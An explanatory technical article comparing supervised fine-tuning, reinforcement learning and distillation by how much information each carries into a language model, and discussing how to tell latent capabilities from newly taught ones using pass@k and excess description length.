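# How fine-tuning methods differ in transmitting new knowledge into language models

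## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, to add knowledge of a field, or to improve its work on mathematics and code. The three main families of methods are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example texts; reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own attempts after scoring them; and distillation, which trains it to match another model. What each method computes affects how much new information it can put into a model. It also affects whether an ability that appears after fine-tuning came from the fine-tuning or was already in the model, which is often unclear.

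### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The network first computes a score for each token, its logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. To write text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

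$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower its log loss on a very large collection of text. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 2.30 for 0.1, and 0 for 1. Each update computes the gradient of the loss (how the loss would change with each weight) and changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

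A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model, received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. The output contained the right answer, but not in a form that users would want from an assistant. Fine-tuning starts from a model like this or from one that has already had some fine-tuning. In either case, "base model" here means the model just before the training step under discussion.

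An invented fact makes the methods easy to compare. Suppose an experimenter makes up a town, Oskelby, and assigns it a random four-digit registry code, 7304. No existing text gives Oskelby's code, and no reasoning leads to it. Suppose each digit is one token and the base model, when asked for the code, gives every digit from 0 to 9 a probability of 0.1 at each position. The model then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering 7304.

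### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a dataset $D$ of prompts with target responses. Its loss is the log loss of pretraining, summed over the tokens of the response:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

In each supervised fine-tuning update, the training program runs the prompt and target response through the model to get the probability of each target token given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. It then adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities. The loss gradient on a target token's logit has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so less likely tokens get a stronger update.

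For Oskelby, the training pair is the question and the answer "7304". The loss on the answer starts at 9.21, or about 2.30 for each of the four digits. At each position, the gradient raises the logit of the correct digit with strength 0.9 and lowers each of the nine others with strength 0.1. The training text contains the code, so the model does not have to guess it first. Continued pretraining applies the same loss to every token of raw documents, such as a made-up gazetteer entry that mentions Oskelby and its code.

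### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes the training text itself. One complete attempt is a rollout, and a reward function $r$ scores it. The reward may come from a learned model of human preferences or, for tasks with checkable answers, from a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training raises the expected reward by following the policy gradient ("policy" is the RL term for the model as a producer of actions):

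$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

In words, sample an attempt, score it, and raise the probability of all its tokens in proportion to the score.

The expression inside the brackets contains the SFT gradient. When only one response $y^*$ earns a reward of 1, the expected policy gradient is exactly $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, which is the SFT update towards $y^*$ multiplied by the model's current probability of producing $y^*$. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same relation in reverse, describing SFT as RL with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for an exact match with the target and zero for everything else. For the Oskelby code, the multiplier is 1/10,000, and the expected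 gradient is an average over many updates that contain nothing about the code and a rare one that does.

Most recent experiments use a version of the policy gradient called GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well the model should expect to do on a prompt. GRPO replaces this network with a comparison among several attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts, scores them, and converts each reward into an advantage:

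$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. If two of eight rollouts on an arithmetic problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The full objective also clips large changes in a token's probability and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 rollouts per question.

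If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains. The reward then contributes no gradient. Only the drift penalty remains, and it pulls the model back towards the reference model regardless of the correct answer. The same problem occurs when every attempt succeeds.

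If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all the attempts in a group of $G$ fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. At $p=0.1$ and $G=16$, a case in *I-SDPO* (2026), 18.5% of groups fail completely. For Oskelby, 99.84% would. Even with groups of 64, it would take about 157 groups on average to get one containing the right code.

All-fail groups are common on ordinary tasks too. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four while training a 9-billion-weight model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every attempt failed in 55% of the groups and succeeded in another 15%, so more than two thirds gave no gradient. Such groups are more common than the average success rate would suggest, because prompts vary widely in difficulty. In a measurement with groups of two, the model never solved 57.5% of the prompts and always solved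 22.5%.

One remedy is to discard uniform groups and sample other prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open RL system for mathematics, reports that this step raised the score on the AIME 2024 competition from 42 to 50. However, the filter discards most hard prompts, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out, so the model learns nothing from them. Nie and colleagues instead give every correct attempt an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other attempts in the group. With groups of four, this raised accuracy from 25.5% before training to 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for the group-centred version. With groups of eight, the two methods reached 85.8% and 81.7% respectively.

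This second remedy produces a gradient from an all-fail group, but it would hardly help with the registry code. The expected gradient from such groups is proportional to $\nabla_\theta p$, which equals $p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$, so the factor of 1/10,000 appears again. Making one wrong code less likely spreads its probability over 9,999 others, only one of which is right.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. In its simplest form the teacher writes responses and the student undergoes SFT on them. A richer form uses the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, and measures the gap between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$. This quantity is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and it changes when they swap places, so there are two versions. Writing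 $\pi_T$ for the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $s$ for the prompt and response so far:

$$\text{forward KL: } \sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)} \qquad \text{reverse KL: } \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_T(a\mid s)}$$

Forward KL penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that have high probability under the teacher, while reverse KL penalises it for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that forward KL differs from the log loss against the teacher's probabilities only by a constant. If the teacher puts all its probability on one token, forward KL is the SFT loss for that token.

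Suppose a teacher model has learned the Oskelby code and, at the first digit, gives "7" a probability of 0.91 and every other digit 0.01. The student starts with 0.1 for each digit. Forward KL compares the two models' probabilities for all ten digits, and an update moves the student's towards the teacher's. Reverse KL over the full distribution compares the same probabilities. Its gradient is different, but its loss starts at nearly the same value (1.85, against 1.80 for forward KL).

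The direction of the KL divergence is a separate choice from the source of the text on which the student and teacher are compared. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that accepts either direction and any mix of fixed responses and the student's own. The method includes the student's own responses because a student trained only on good responses never practises continuing from its own mistakes, so one early error can lead to others.

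On-policy distillation trains entirely on the student's rollouts, usually with reverse KL. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes an update that fits into existing RL code. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes in a single pass the probability it would have given to each token. Each token's advantage, used in an RL update, is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. In one of their examples, a small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The method heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

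If the student starts its answer about Oskelby with "7", that token gets an advantage of +2.21, and if it starts with "2", the token gets −2.30. One rollout in ten therefore pushes the student towards the correct first digit, whereas GRPO needs all four digits to be right in the same attempt. This version uses only the token the student wrote. Comparing the whole distribution would include the "7" every time, but it requires handling the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. A common compromise is to compare only the most likely tokens (the top 16 in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026)). It is less clear what happens after a wrong first digit. No continuation of "2" is correct, and Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student after a faulty beginning.

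In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt includes extra information, such as a reference solution or, here, a note that Oskelby's code is 7304. The student's prompt contains only the question.

### The methods on two axes

Training is on-policy when the current model generates the text it is trained on, and off-policy when the text comes from another source. Song and Zheng count even responses from an earlier version of the same model as off-policy. Thinking Machines classifies SFT, RL and on-policy distillation by whether the training is on-policy and how often feedback arrives.

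| Who wrote the training text | Feedback on every token | Feedback once per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Another source (off-policy) | Continued pretraining, SFT, distillation on fixed text | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO |
| The current model (on-policy) | On-policy distillation | RL, including GRPO |

The upper right cell holds rejection-sampling fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which later experiments use as comparisons. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples responses from the starting model, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. DPO takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, measured against a frozen reference model. Like GRPO, rejection sampling can't teach the registry code until a sample contains 7304, because there is no correct response to keep. DPO can teach the code without such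 a sample only if somebody writes it into the preferred response.

How often feedback arrives also limits how much a model can learn from one attempt. In RL, this limit is a roughly fixed number of bits, however long the attempt is.

Any of these methods can update all of a model's weights or only a small added set. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

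### Measuring success over many samples

A single sampled answer can miss something the model produces only occasionally. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ answers and checking them gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number $n$ of answers per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

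$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and $k=3$, 56 of the 120 possible selections contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is $1-56/120$, or 0.53. The simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives 0.49 and is too low on average.

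A model can solve many more problems when it is allowed many samples instead of one. Chen and colleagues' code model Codex solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The best temperature can also depend on the number of samples. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied answers are more likely to include a correct one.

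A model can have a high pass@k without knowing the answer. The base model that guesses evenly across all registry codes has a pass@1 of 0.01% on Oskelby, a pass@1,000 of 9.5% and a pass@10,000 of 63%, though it has learned nothing about the town.

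## When a capability counts as new and when as latent

Whether an ability counts as new depends on what kind of thing it is and on how hard anyone looked for it before fine-tuning.

### Facts, skills and behavioural traits

A fact is an association that the model cannot work out from other things it knows. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) represents facts as tuples such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and Oskelby's code has the same form: (Oskelby, registry code, 7304). A skill is a procedure for using or combining what the model knows that carries over to new cases. For example, a model that has learned long multiplication can multiply two numbers that never appeared together in its training text. A behavioural trait is a stable tendency in how a model responds, such as agreeing with users who say something false.

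A model can produce the same answer by recalling a fact or by using a skill. It may have memorised that 48 × 73 is 3,504, or it may calculate the product, and also asking for 49 × 73 helps to tell which. The classification also depends on what else the model knows. A model that knows a town's population and area can calculate its population density, but one that knows nothing about the town has to learn the density as a fact.

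Traits usually have no correct answer, so experimenters measure how often they appear. Pretraining text contains both flattery and blunt criticism, and a base model can usually write either. If fine-tuning raises the share of flattering replies from 5% to 60%, the model could already flatter, and its higher rate of unprompted flattery is new.

### Why "latent" needs a budget

An ability is latent if the base model has it but does not show it under ordinary prompting. Elicitation is training that brings out a latent ability, and teaching is training that adds one the base model lacks. All three definitions depend on what it means for a model to "have" an ability.

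*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives one formal way to distinguish present, latent and absent capabilities. A capability is present if the model's average score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and holds up when the wording changes slightly. It is latent if prompting or steering (changing the model's internal activations while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. The definition is workable, but it counts a capability as absent if only fine-tuning can bring it out, even if the fine-tuning changes just ten weights out of billions.

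A looser definition, which called an ability present if the model could produce the right output at all, would include almost any ability. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, every finite string that the generation rules permit is possible, because softmax gives every token a positive probability as long as the logits are finite. The definition would therefore count a ten-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, even though the whole answer has a probability of $10^{-30}$ and would take about 30 trillion years on average to appear at a billion samples a second.

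*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems the model can solve at least once with unlimited sampling. Taken literally, this definition puts every problem with a finite answer inside the boundary from the start, so training could never expand it. The paper's measurements are meaningful because sampling stops at 64 attempts.

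Wu and colleagues include the limit in their definition, counting a question $x$ as accessible if the probability $s(x)$ that one sampled response is correct exceeds a stated threshold $\epsilon$. If the success rate is far below $1/n$, $n$ samples will rarely include a correct response. A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it looks, since after 64 failures in a row the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is still 4.6%.

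The number of samples is only one part of the budget. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the term "accessible support" for the behaviours a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and optimisation, and with a limit on how far training may move it from its starting point. They call training elicitation if it changes the probabilities of behaviours within this set, and creation if it changes the set. Zhai and colleagues add to the budget the number of rounds in which a model may use a tool. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model may need one search for the director and another for the nationality. If it is allowed only one search, more attempts will not give it the page with the nationality.

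Calling a capability latent requires specifying the number of attempts, the sampling temperature, the prompt and the permitted tools, because without these limits any output could count as something the base model could already produce.

### Repeated sampling and better prompting

The simplest test is the base model's pass@k at a large $k$. Its main weakness, as with the registry code, is that it counts lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The base model solved all of them with 8,192 attempts per problem, but a program that picked one of the 30 values at random would solve 97% with 100 attempts per problem.

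Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the model's answers are correct. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

As $k$ grows, the weight moves towards very small values of τ. The weighted average of τ is $1/(k+1)$, so pass@1,000 mostly measures how many problems have a success rate of around one in a thousand or more. On five sets of mathematics problems unlike those used for training, the base model reached a 20% success rate on 14.9% of problems and an 80% success rate on 1.1%. Reporting several thresholds reveals guessing, but someone must still decide which threshold counts as having the ability.

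Sampling can also miss an ability the model has. If a model misreads a question, thousands of samples may repeat the misreading, and rewording the question may help. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts questions that a model answers wrongly in their original wording but correctly in at least one paraphrase. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gap between answering correctly in any wording and doing so consistently was widest for models of middling accuracy, and it remained even for the strongest. The paper interprets the gap as latent knowledge. Some of it may be luck, because scoring the best of several wordings rewards lucky guesses, as pass@k does. Ten independent random guesses on a four-option question include the right option 94% of the time.

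Prompting can also fail to bring out information that is present inside the model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether models represent which capabilities a request calls for, both by asking them after showing them four examples and by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the probes were right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time and the models' own answers 54% to 69%. This gap overstates what was hidden, because the probes also learned from labelled examples, and classifiers without access to the activations reached 83% to 86%. On a deliberately misleading test set, the probes had a clearer lead, with about 60% against less than 39%. The activations seem to contain extra information there, but a probe's success does not establish that the model can use it when writing an answer.

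Prompting has the opposite weakness when the prompt supplies the missing information. Almost any model will output Oskelby's code if the prompt includes it. A fair prompt for a fact can change the wording, format or instructions, but it must not contain the answer.

### Excess description length

The remaining test is how little training brings the ability out. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures that amount of training in bits, using the fact that better predictions allow shorter codes. The length of an ideal code for a label, in bits, equals the model's base-2 log loss on that label. A label takes 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, 13.3 bits at 1 in 10,000, and 0.05 bits at 0.966.

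Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a base model and have agreed on a training procedure. Alice has a set of questions with their labels, and Bob has only the questions. Alice encodes the first label using the model's prediction and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on it, and Alice encodes the next label using the updated model. By the end, Bob can reproduce Alice's trained model exactly without having received any weights. The total number of bits she sent is the description length of the labels:

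$$\text{MDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights after training on the first $i-1$ labels. Some of these bits reflect uncertainty that training never removes. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts them:

$$\text{EDL}=\text{MDL}-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The final weights are $\theta^*$, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits per label that the final model needs on new examples from the same source. Training may take several passes over the data to reach $\theta^*$, but only the first pass counts towards the MDL.

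Suppose a model is trained on 100 yes-or-no labels. It predicts the first 10 at chance, so each takes 1 bit to encode. It then learns the task, and the other 90 take 0.05 bits each, for a total of 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 bits. The final model would need 0.05 bits for each of 100 new labels, or 5 bits in all, so the EDL is 14.5 − 5 = 9.5 bits. Suppose another model starts and finishes with the same accuracy as the first, but needs 1,000 labels at 1 bit each before it learns the task. If each later label takes 0.05 bits, as it also does under the final model, the EDL is 1,000 − 50 = 950 bits. Accuracy before and after training would not distinguish the two cases.

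One example can be enough when the model only needs to know which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues note that a base model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example can show which kind of answer is wanted. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain input. A "yes" label then identifies the rule and provides 3 bits of information. Donoway and colleagues also state a general limit under which a yes-or-no label could contribute at most 1 bit, but this limit holds for the average label, and a surprising label can provide more.

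Random labels give an EDL of about zero. If 100 labels come from coin flips, the model needs about 1 bit to encode each label when it first sees it, or about 100 bits in total. It may memorise all 100 on later passes, but this doesn't help it predict new coin flips, so the final model still needs about 100 bits for 100 new labels, and the difference between the two totals is about zero. If memorising makes the model overconfident on new examples, its test loss rises above 1 bit per label and the EDL can be negative.

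Invented facts behave like random labels when the test asks about different facts. A model that memorises the four-digit codes of 1,000 made-up towns has stored about 13,300 bits, but it predicts the codes of other towns no better than before, except that it may have learned how long the codes are. Its EDL is close to zero, so EDL is a better measure of rules than of memorised facts. Measuring memorisation requires testing the model on the training items themselves. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) does this with random tokens, where any compression must come from stored information, and finds that full fine-tuning stores 3.95 bits per weight.

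The result for facts changes if the test reuses them. Donoway and colleagues analyse a task made up of $K$ separate items, each of which the model learns on first sight. If an unknown item costs $\Delta$ bits more than a known one, the expected EDL after $n$ random draws is approximately

$$\text{EDL}\approx K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\tfrac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

EDL is the difference between two terms. The first counts $\Delta$ extra bits for each of the about $K(1-e^{-n/K})$ different items the model has seen. The second, which is subtracted, is $n$ times the average number of extra bits per test question. That average is $\Delta e^{-n/K}$, because a fraction $e^{-n/K}$ of test questions are about items the model has not seen, and each of those still takes $\Delta$ extra bits.

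With 1,000 towns at 13.3 bits each, this gives 0.6 bits per training example after 100 examples, a peak of 4.0 bits after about 1,790, and 1.3 bits after 10,000. The figure starts low because most test questions are about towns the model hasn't seen, so the codes it has learned rarely help. It rises as training covers more towns, and later falls because most examples repeat a town the model already knows. Donoway and colleagues treat an initial rise in EDL per example as a sign of teaching. In elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start, because the first few examples provide most of what the model needs.

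### What the measurements found

In *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026), Donoway and colleagues applied EDL to Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation required orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. EDL per example also followed the two predicted patterns.

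Two controls strengthen this result. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, so it does not simply measure the amount of training. They also taught a model multiplication in operator notation before training it on a task that had shown the teaching pattern. The task then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information it required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is the most direct evidence that EDL depends on prior knowledge, because the experimenters changed that knowledge themselves.

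*Bits That Count* also used EDL to predict when LoRA would do worse than full fine-tuning. LoRA began to fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable weight in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit per weight in teaching. Donoway and colleagues attribute the difference to how much new structure each requires, but have no theory for the exact values.

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as on the model and data. If a lower learning rate made the model in the earlier example guess for 20 labels instead of 10, its EDL would double to 19 bits, although it knew no less at the start. Learning an answer format can also dominate the early figures, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens. A low EDL is evidence of a latent ability only if performance improved a great deal, since a model that learned nothing would also have a low EDL. The analysis covers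 only supervised fine-tuning, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to RL and preference optimisation would need further work, so EDL cannot yet be used to compare SFT with RL.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, trained only randomly chosen subsets of a model's weights and measured how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this recovered. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gap, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. An S-shaped (logistic) curve described the relation between the number of trained weights and the share of the gap recovered. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model families and sizes, including reasoning models, and when models could use more computation to answer.

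At 32 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 3,200 bits, and at the 3.95 bits per weight measured for memorisation, about 400. That is too little for a large body of facts, so most of what the improved model uses must be in the weights that stayed frozen. Choosing the weights at random doesn't seem to give a special advantage either. Rios (2025), in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, found that training randomly chosen weights was competitive with LoRA when the number of trained weights was similar, and 13 trained weights were enough in an RL experiment with an adapter called *TinyLoRA*.

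It is less clear what the recovered half of the gap consists of. A base model may lose many points because it continues a question instead of answering it, and training a few weights could correct that without affecting harder abilities. "Up to half" also describes only the best cases. The experiment gives an upper bound on how many weights an improvement needs, because a better choice of weights might need fewer. A small number of trained weights is therefore stronger evidence of elicitation than a large number is of teaching.

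### Hard cases

Two of the three tests can wrongly classify the Oskelby code as latent. With a budget of 10,000 samples, the base model will probably guess the code, so it would count as latent under the sampling test. It can also count as latent under the training test, because one example may be enough for the model to learn it. Only the prompting test correctly classifies the code as new, since no fair change of wording raises the success rate.

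Comparing the model's probability for the correct code with its probabilities for wrong codes solves the problem. The model gives 7304 the same probability as any other four-digit number, so it has no information about which is correct. If it gave 7304 a probability of 1 in 100, it would have 6.6 of the 13.3 bits needed to identify the code, and training would have to supply the other 6.7. The training example that teaches the code from scratch supplies all 13.3 bits, and it is small because there is little to learn.

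This case also shows a weakness in equating elicitation with a change in the probabilities of things the model could already produce. Li and Liu analyse RL with a penalty for drifting from the base model $p_0$. For a reward $R$ and a penalty strength $\beta$, the best possible trained model is

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With a reward of 1 for the correct code, 0 for all others and $\beta=0.1$, the correct code's probability rises from 0.01% to 69%. Mathematically, this only reweights answers that were available before. Yet the base model had no preference for the right code, so the information about which one to favour came entirely from the reward. For arbitrary facts, reweighting can be teaching.

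A procedure built from known steps is harder to classify. Suppose a task takes five steps in a row, and the base model gets each right with a probability of 0.2. It completes all five once in 3,125 attempts on average. The chance of seeing at least one success is 2% with 64 attempts and 96% with 10,000. If training raises the success rate of each step to 0.9, the whole procedure works 59% of the time. Before training, the model could sometimes perform each step but could not reliably complete all five, so whether the procedure counts as latent depends on how many attempts are allowed. Li and Liu describe tasks like this as lying behind a "barrier", because the model has to pass through several unlikely intermediate states to succeed.

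Zhai and colleagues tested a short version of this case with questions that need two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO. With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the base model solved 77 of 100 test questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model had missed and missed one that it had solved. They call this a real expansion of capability, but the count alone is weak evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time. They also found that RL shifted the model towards strategies it already had, and that most of the improvement came from how it used the retrieved information. These findings are consistent with both a new combination of existing steps and better elicitation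 of a combination the model already had.

When researchers build a model with a hidden ability, they know in advance that the ability is latent. *The Elicitation Game* found that prompting could reveal such abilities on multiple-choice questions, but that only fine-tuning worked for code generation in the models most resistant to elicitation.

### Two ends of a scale

Latent and new are best understood as the ends of a scale, because the probability of success varies continuously and any dividing line depends on the chosen threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds. Tasks below the lower one are practically impossible for a model, tasks above the upper one are solved reliably, and the rest fall in between. Li and Liu distinguish four regimes, ranging from stable behaviour through rare behaviour and barriers to behaviour with zero probability. An ordinary softmax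 model never assigns a behaviour exactly zero probability, so the last regime is a limit that the others approach.

Donoway and colleagues' formula allows every case between a new capability and a latent one, although they call the two EDL patterns qualitatively distinct. The best argument for two separate kinds is that a rising curve and a falling one look like different processes. If a model already knows 90% of the 1,000 town codes, however, only a tenth of the information is missing, and the EDL curve is a tenth as high. At 99% it is a hundredth as high, and any small saving from learning the answer format could hide the rise. In the multiplication experiment, changing what the model had learned earlier also moved one task from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern.

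The scale has a clear zero for arbitrary facts, where a model may favour the right answer no more than any wrong one. It has no obvious zero for skills, because a model that cannot carry out a procedure may still know most of its steps. It is therefore more informative to report how often the base model succeeds at a skill under a stated budget, and how many bits of training it needs to become reliable, than to call the skill latent or new.

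## How much information each training signal carries

Excess description length does not yet cover RL. A cruder way to compare RL with SFT is by the maximum number of bits each training signal could deliver. This maximum is far lower for RL, which is why people often argue that RL can add little to a model and must mostly bring out what the model already has.

### The argument from bits

When a program marks each attempt as right or wrong, the information in its verdict depends on how predictable the verdict was. For a success rate of $p$, the average number of bits is the entropy

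$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a pass/fail verdict peaks at 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. It falls to about 0.08 bits at a success rate of 0.01 and about 0.011 bits at 0.001. If the model always fails or always succeeds, the verdict provides no information, just as a group with uniform rewards provides no gradient in GRPO.

SFT gives a signal at every token. A target token to which the model assigned probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. Training data usually carries about 1 bit per token, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). A worked solution of 1,000 tokens therefore carries about 1,000 bits, while a right-or-wrong verdict on an attempt of the same length carries at most one.

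The argument also needs the premise that a model cannot absorb more than the signal holds. Thinking Machines proves this for the policy gradient. The update from one attempt is $G = S\cdot A$, where $S$ is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability and $A$ is its advantage. Let $R$ stand for the reward function, which the model does not know, and let $I(G;R)$ be the mutual information, the number of bits that $G$ reveals about $R$. Given the training so far,

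$$I(G;R)\;\le\; I\big((S,A);R\big)\;=\;I(A;R\mid S)\;\le\; H(A)$$

The first step holds because the program computes $G$ from $S$ and $A$, so $G$ cannot contain more information about $R$ than they do. The second holds because the model writes its attempt before anything scores it, so $S$ alone contains no information about the reward. The limit is therefore the entropy of the advantage, which is at most 1 bit if the advantage has two possible values, regardless of the number of weights or the length of the attempt.

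The second step has an exception when the model can use a search tool, because its attempt may then contain outside information before any reward arrives. A model that looked up Oskelby and read its code would write 7304 without guessing, and the one-bit limit would not apply to what it read.

The argument is strongest when the model has no such help, as with the registry code. One supervised example supplies all 13.3 bits, while the verdict on a blind guess supplies only 0.0015 on average. A wrong first guess rules out a single code and gives 0.00014 bits, while a right one gives all 13.3. The limit of one bit per attempt therefore applies to the average, and most of the information arrives with the first success.

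The gap between the two signals grows as the success rate falls. For a question with one correct answer, the figures are:

| Success rate | Bits in the correct answer | Average bits in a verdict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 870 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 0.0015 | 9,000 |

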